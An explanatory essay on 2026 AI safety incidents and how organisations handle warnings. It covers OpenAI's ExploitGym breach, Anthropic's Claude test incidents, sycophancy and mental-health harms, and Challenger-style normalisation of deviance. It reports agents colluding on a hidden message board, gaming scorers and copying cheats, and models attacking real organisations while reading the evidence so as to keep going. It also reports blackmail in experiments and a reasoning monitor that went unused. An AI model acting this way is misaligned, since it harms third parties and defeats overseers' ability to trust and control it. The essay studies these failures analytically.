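In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters, called the "flag". The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some left notes for one another in a service meant for installing software, and it gradually became a message board.

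According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had been given impossible tasks, which the test's makers had not intended. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

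The agents soon worked out the flags without doing the tasks. However, they expected the scorer to also check how they had found the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face's computers to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little working time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results. More than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. A few refused. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

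Researchers had foreseen parts of this, though one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), named collusion as one of three main ways that groups of agents fail, and Delaney and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 how little the leading companies published on the subject. Researchers in AI control had planned for copies of a model colluding against their human supervisors, but METR found a different motive. At least a fifth of the agents it studied were interested in tampering with their own records, and in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. Some agents gave up their own results for the group, which was quite unlike the self-protecting maximiser of earlier theory. Reward hacking and collusion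 had both been predicted, but researchers had mostly studied them separately, and in this incident they occurred together.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the first notes in May, and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. METR also acknowledges considering that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

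Poor security made the agents look more capable than they were, at least in some cases. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that "the front door was left open" for some of the other outside accounts that the agents reached.

Experiments published in November in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggest that the spread of cheating among the agents was not a fluke. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared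 with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Or they may simply learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

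Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, leaving 191 free to choose whether to cheat. At most six of those, or 3 per cent, could see the planted cheater's work. After a few rounds 30 per cent were cheating, so most of them must have picked it up from other agents or started independently. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12 per cent. On a second problem no agents cheated, so the result depends heavily on the task.

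Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Vaid points out that earlier research on reward hacking mostly tested agents one at a time. This is partly because companies began using large teams of agents widely only in 2026. But OpenAI was already training models to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised notes came from that training. It had the systems and a commercial reason to study them before July.

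### Tests that reached real systems

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. In September Anthropic published a longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had searched about 481 million records and found a fourth case, from January.

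In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

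In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to judge a single piece of the evidence real when they saw it without the history. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

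A related incident supports this reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The institute later replayed the scenario. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

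Safety researchers had worried for years about models that can recognise a test, mainly because such a model might behave well only until the test was over. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments supported this concern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was a test. In 2026 the opposite problem appeared, when the belief that "this is only a test" became a reason to attack. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It now has one, a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

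AI escape was already a concern by 2002, when Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its keeper into letting it out. In Anthropic's tests, the AI didn't have to persuade anyone because the connection was already open. An ordinary security engineer might have been better prepared for that than a theorist of superintelligence. One outside expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the OpenAI breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

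Anthropic and OpenAI ran these tests, with the usual safeguards switched off, because they had foreseen that criminals might use AI for cyberattacks. Their threat model covered people misusing the model after release, but they gave much less attention to what the model might do during the tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026 that Meta and Google had made similar mistakes. Four companies failed in much the same way within a year, so the cause is unlikely to be one careless team.

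### Emotional harm and delusion

Weizenbaum warned of emotional harm from chatbots half a century before the lawsuits. After watching people confide in ELIZA, he wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His evidence was a few anecdotes, and hardly anyone then had access to such a program.

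Later warnings were more specific. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), listed the danger that people would treat a human-like system as a person and trust it too much. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that a conversation that feels human could feed a delusion when the user knows the other party is a machine. That March, Belgian newspapers had reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his climate fears with a chatbot named Eliza.

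OpenAI did study users' emotional attachment to its models. Its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o described testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, and it called for more research. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a four-week trial of about 1,000 people, in which the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI did not base a release requirement on either finding.

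A month later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated scores were good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company had no specific release test for sycophancy, although researchers at Anthropic had measured the tendency in five AI assistants in 2023.

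In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which tests of single answers would not reveal. That October it estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to

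0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

for the first group and 1.2 million for the second. OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before each release.

These numbers don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's illness. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week without it, and it may have helped some of them. Courts have yet to rule on the allegations in the lawsuits. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reports that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

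Character.AI's product was companionship, so it had more reason than most developers to test for emotional dependence. It did not bar under-18s from open-ended chat until late 2025, more than a year after the mother of a 14-year-old user sued it over his death.

By 2026, sycophancy and effects on mental health had reached the AI safety community's own agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that developers measure sycophancy and study mental health effects through cautious, gradual releases modelled on clinical trials, though little of this would have been new to psychiatrists.

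The cultural explanation fits the delay better than it fits the break-ins. The warnings were public and fairly specific, and at least one came from inside a leading company. But the problem they described had no score, involved no sudden disaster, and was not on the lists of risks that could stop a release.

### How an organisation gets used to warning signs

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

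The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas had damaged an O-ring, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet led to disaster.

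Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They describe four conditions that encourage it:

- Production pressure: people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- False assurance: each success without an accident makes the next approval easier.
- Structural secrecy: the division of work keeps information from those who could act on it.
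- Weak outside oversight: the overseer comes to rely on the organisation it oversees, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in provides the clearest evidence for any of these at an AI company. Agents began leaving one another notes in May. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

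OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board or its importance. This is a clear case of structural secrecy, because the company had the information but the people with authority did not. It is weaker evidence of normalised deviance. The shuttle's engineers accepted O-ring damage over five years and recorded their reasons, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within about two months and nobody has published the reasons for the advice of 27 June.

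OpenAI also had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests, so the most dangerous experiments had less supervision than many ordinary ones. OpenAI estimated that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Their three historical cases all ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often organisations in the same conditions avoid disaster. As a test, they suggest that a company that is learning would change its safety rules after new evidence about safety, while one that is drifting would relax them after moves by its competitors. OpenAI's record gives some support to both readings. Its 2025 framework lets it loosen requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, but in 2026 it tightened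 its rules after the break-in.

### Why a safety culture is hard to install

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, reaches a similar diagnosis through engineering. The paper's main lesson from disasters such as Chernobyl is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. This applies to the July break-in, where the agents were meant to stay offline and install software through OpenAI's package service. The service needed internet access to fetch that software, which gave the agents a route to the internet.

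Yet Kroll and colleagues also dismiss the whole study of risk "from AI", which they associate with effective altruism and speculation about future inventions. The community they criticise had thought far more than safety engineers about AI agents escaping control, while safety engineers knew more about how organisations mishandle warnings. A company that listened to only one group would have been badly prepared for what happened in July.

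A training course won't give AI companies a better safety culture, because culture in the sociologist Susan Silbey's sense includes who holds power and whose knowledge counts, and a course changes neither. Silbey objected in 2009 that engineers talk about culture as though it were an operating system they could install, and Kroll and colleagues repeat her objection. Thiokol's engineers felt free to object, but they were overruled. Appointing an official critic may not help much either, since devil's advocates in experiments had little effect when colleagues saw their dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

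### Pauses, safety cases and resignations

OpenAI's response in 2026 went well beyond training courses and included a partial pause in model training in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gave the break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability as reasons for the pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety work.

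The new controls soon failed. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The second pause probably shows both that the first fixes were inadequate and that OpenAI had become quicker to stop.

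OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the same principle to whole training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. NASA did the opposite before the Challenger launch, when it expected Thiokol's engineers to show that the launch was unsafe. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. OpenAI also writes and judges its own safety cases, so their value depends heavily on whether anyone with authority is trying to find flaws in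 them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the risk of extinction within a decade but judged current models low-risk. This estimate is partly consistent with Coxon's warning about the danger, but it does not settle whether Anthropic is handling that danger responsibly.

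David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Someone who writes a company's safety reports is well placed to know how it treats bad news. But satisfied staff seldom announce that they are staying, so resignations alone give a lopsided sample. Resignations can still have an effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked them, along with former researchers' warnings, to Sam Altman's suggestion at a staff meeting in September that rival companies might pause together. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. If many do,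 the companies will lose some of their sincerest internal critics.

### Counting the warnings that did not come true

The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers and managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The danger of cold became obvious only when the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

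A review of warnings about AI should also count those that did not come true, because listing only the correct predictions would make critics look more accurate than they were. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected a flood of AI forgeries. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but few researchers found the expected flood either.

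The most important unresolved case is biology. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told the US Senate that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Three years later nobody had publicly reported one. But his forecast was about capability, and on that he was closer to being right. Bengio and colleagues report that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some biological and chemical tests, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. The absence of attacks may mean that knowledge was never the main obstacle, or that the few people who want to attempt one have not yet succeeded.

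Warnings also differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. A forecast that names the system, the harm and the year can fail, whereas "AI agents may collude" was bound to come true eventually. By that standard, Østergaard's question about psychosis was a better warning than most of those about groups of agents. The incidents are also some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. METR found agents trying to deceive a scoring program, but no sign of a plan against people in the records it saw.

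California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The 27 June alert looks damning to anyone who knows what happened in July. To judge fairly, a court would need to know what the on-call staff could see that day and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.
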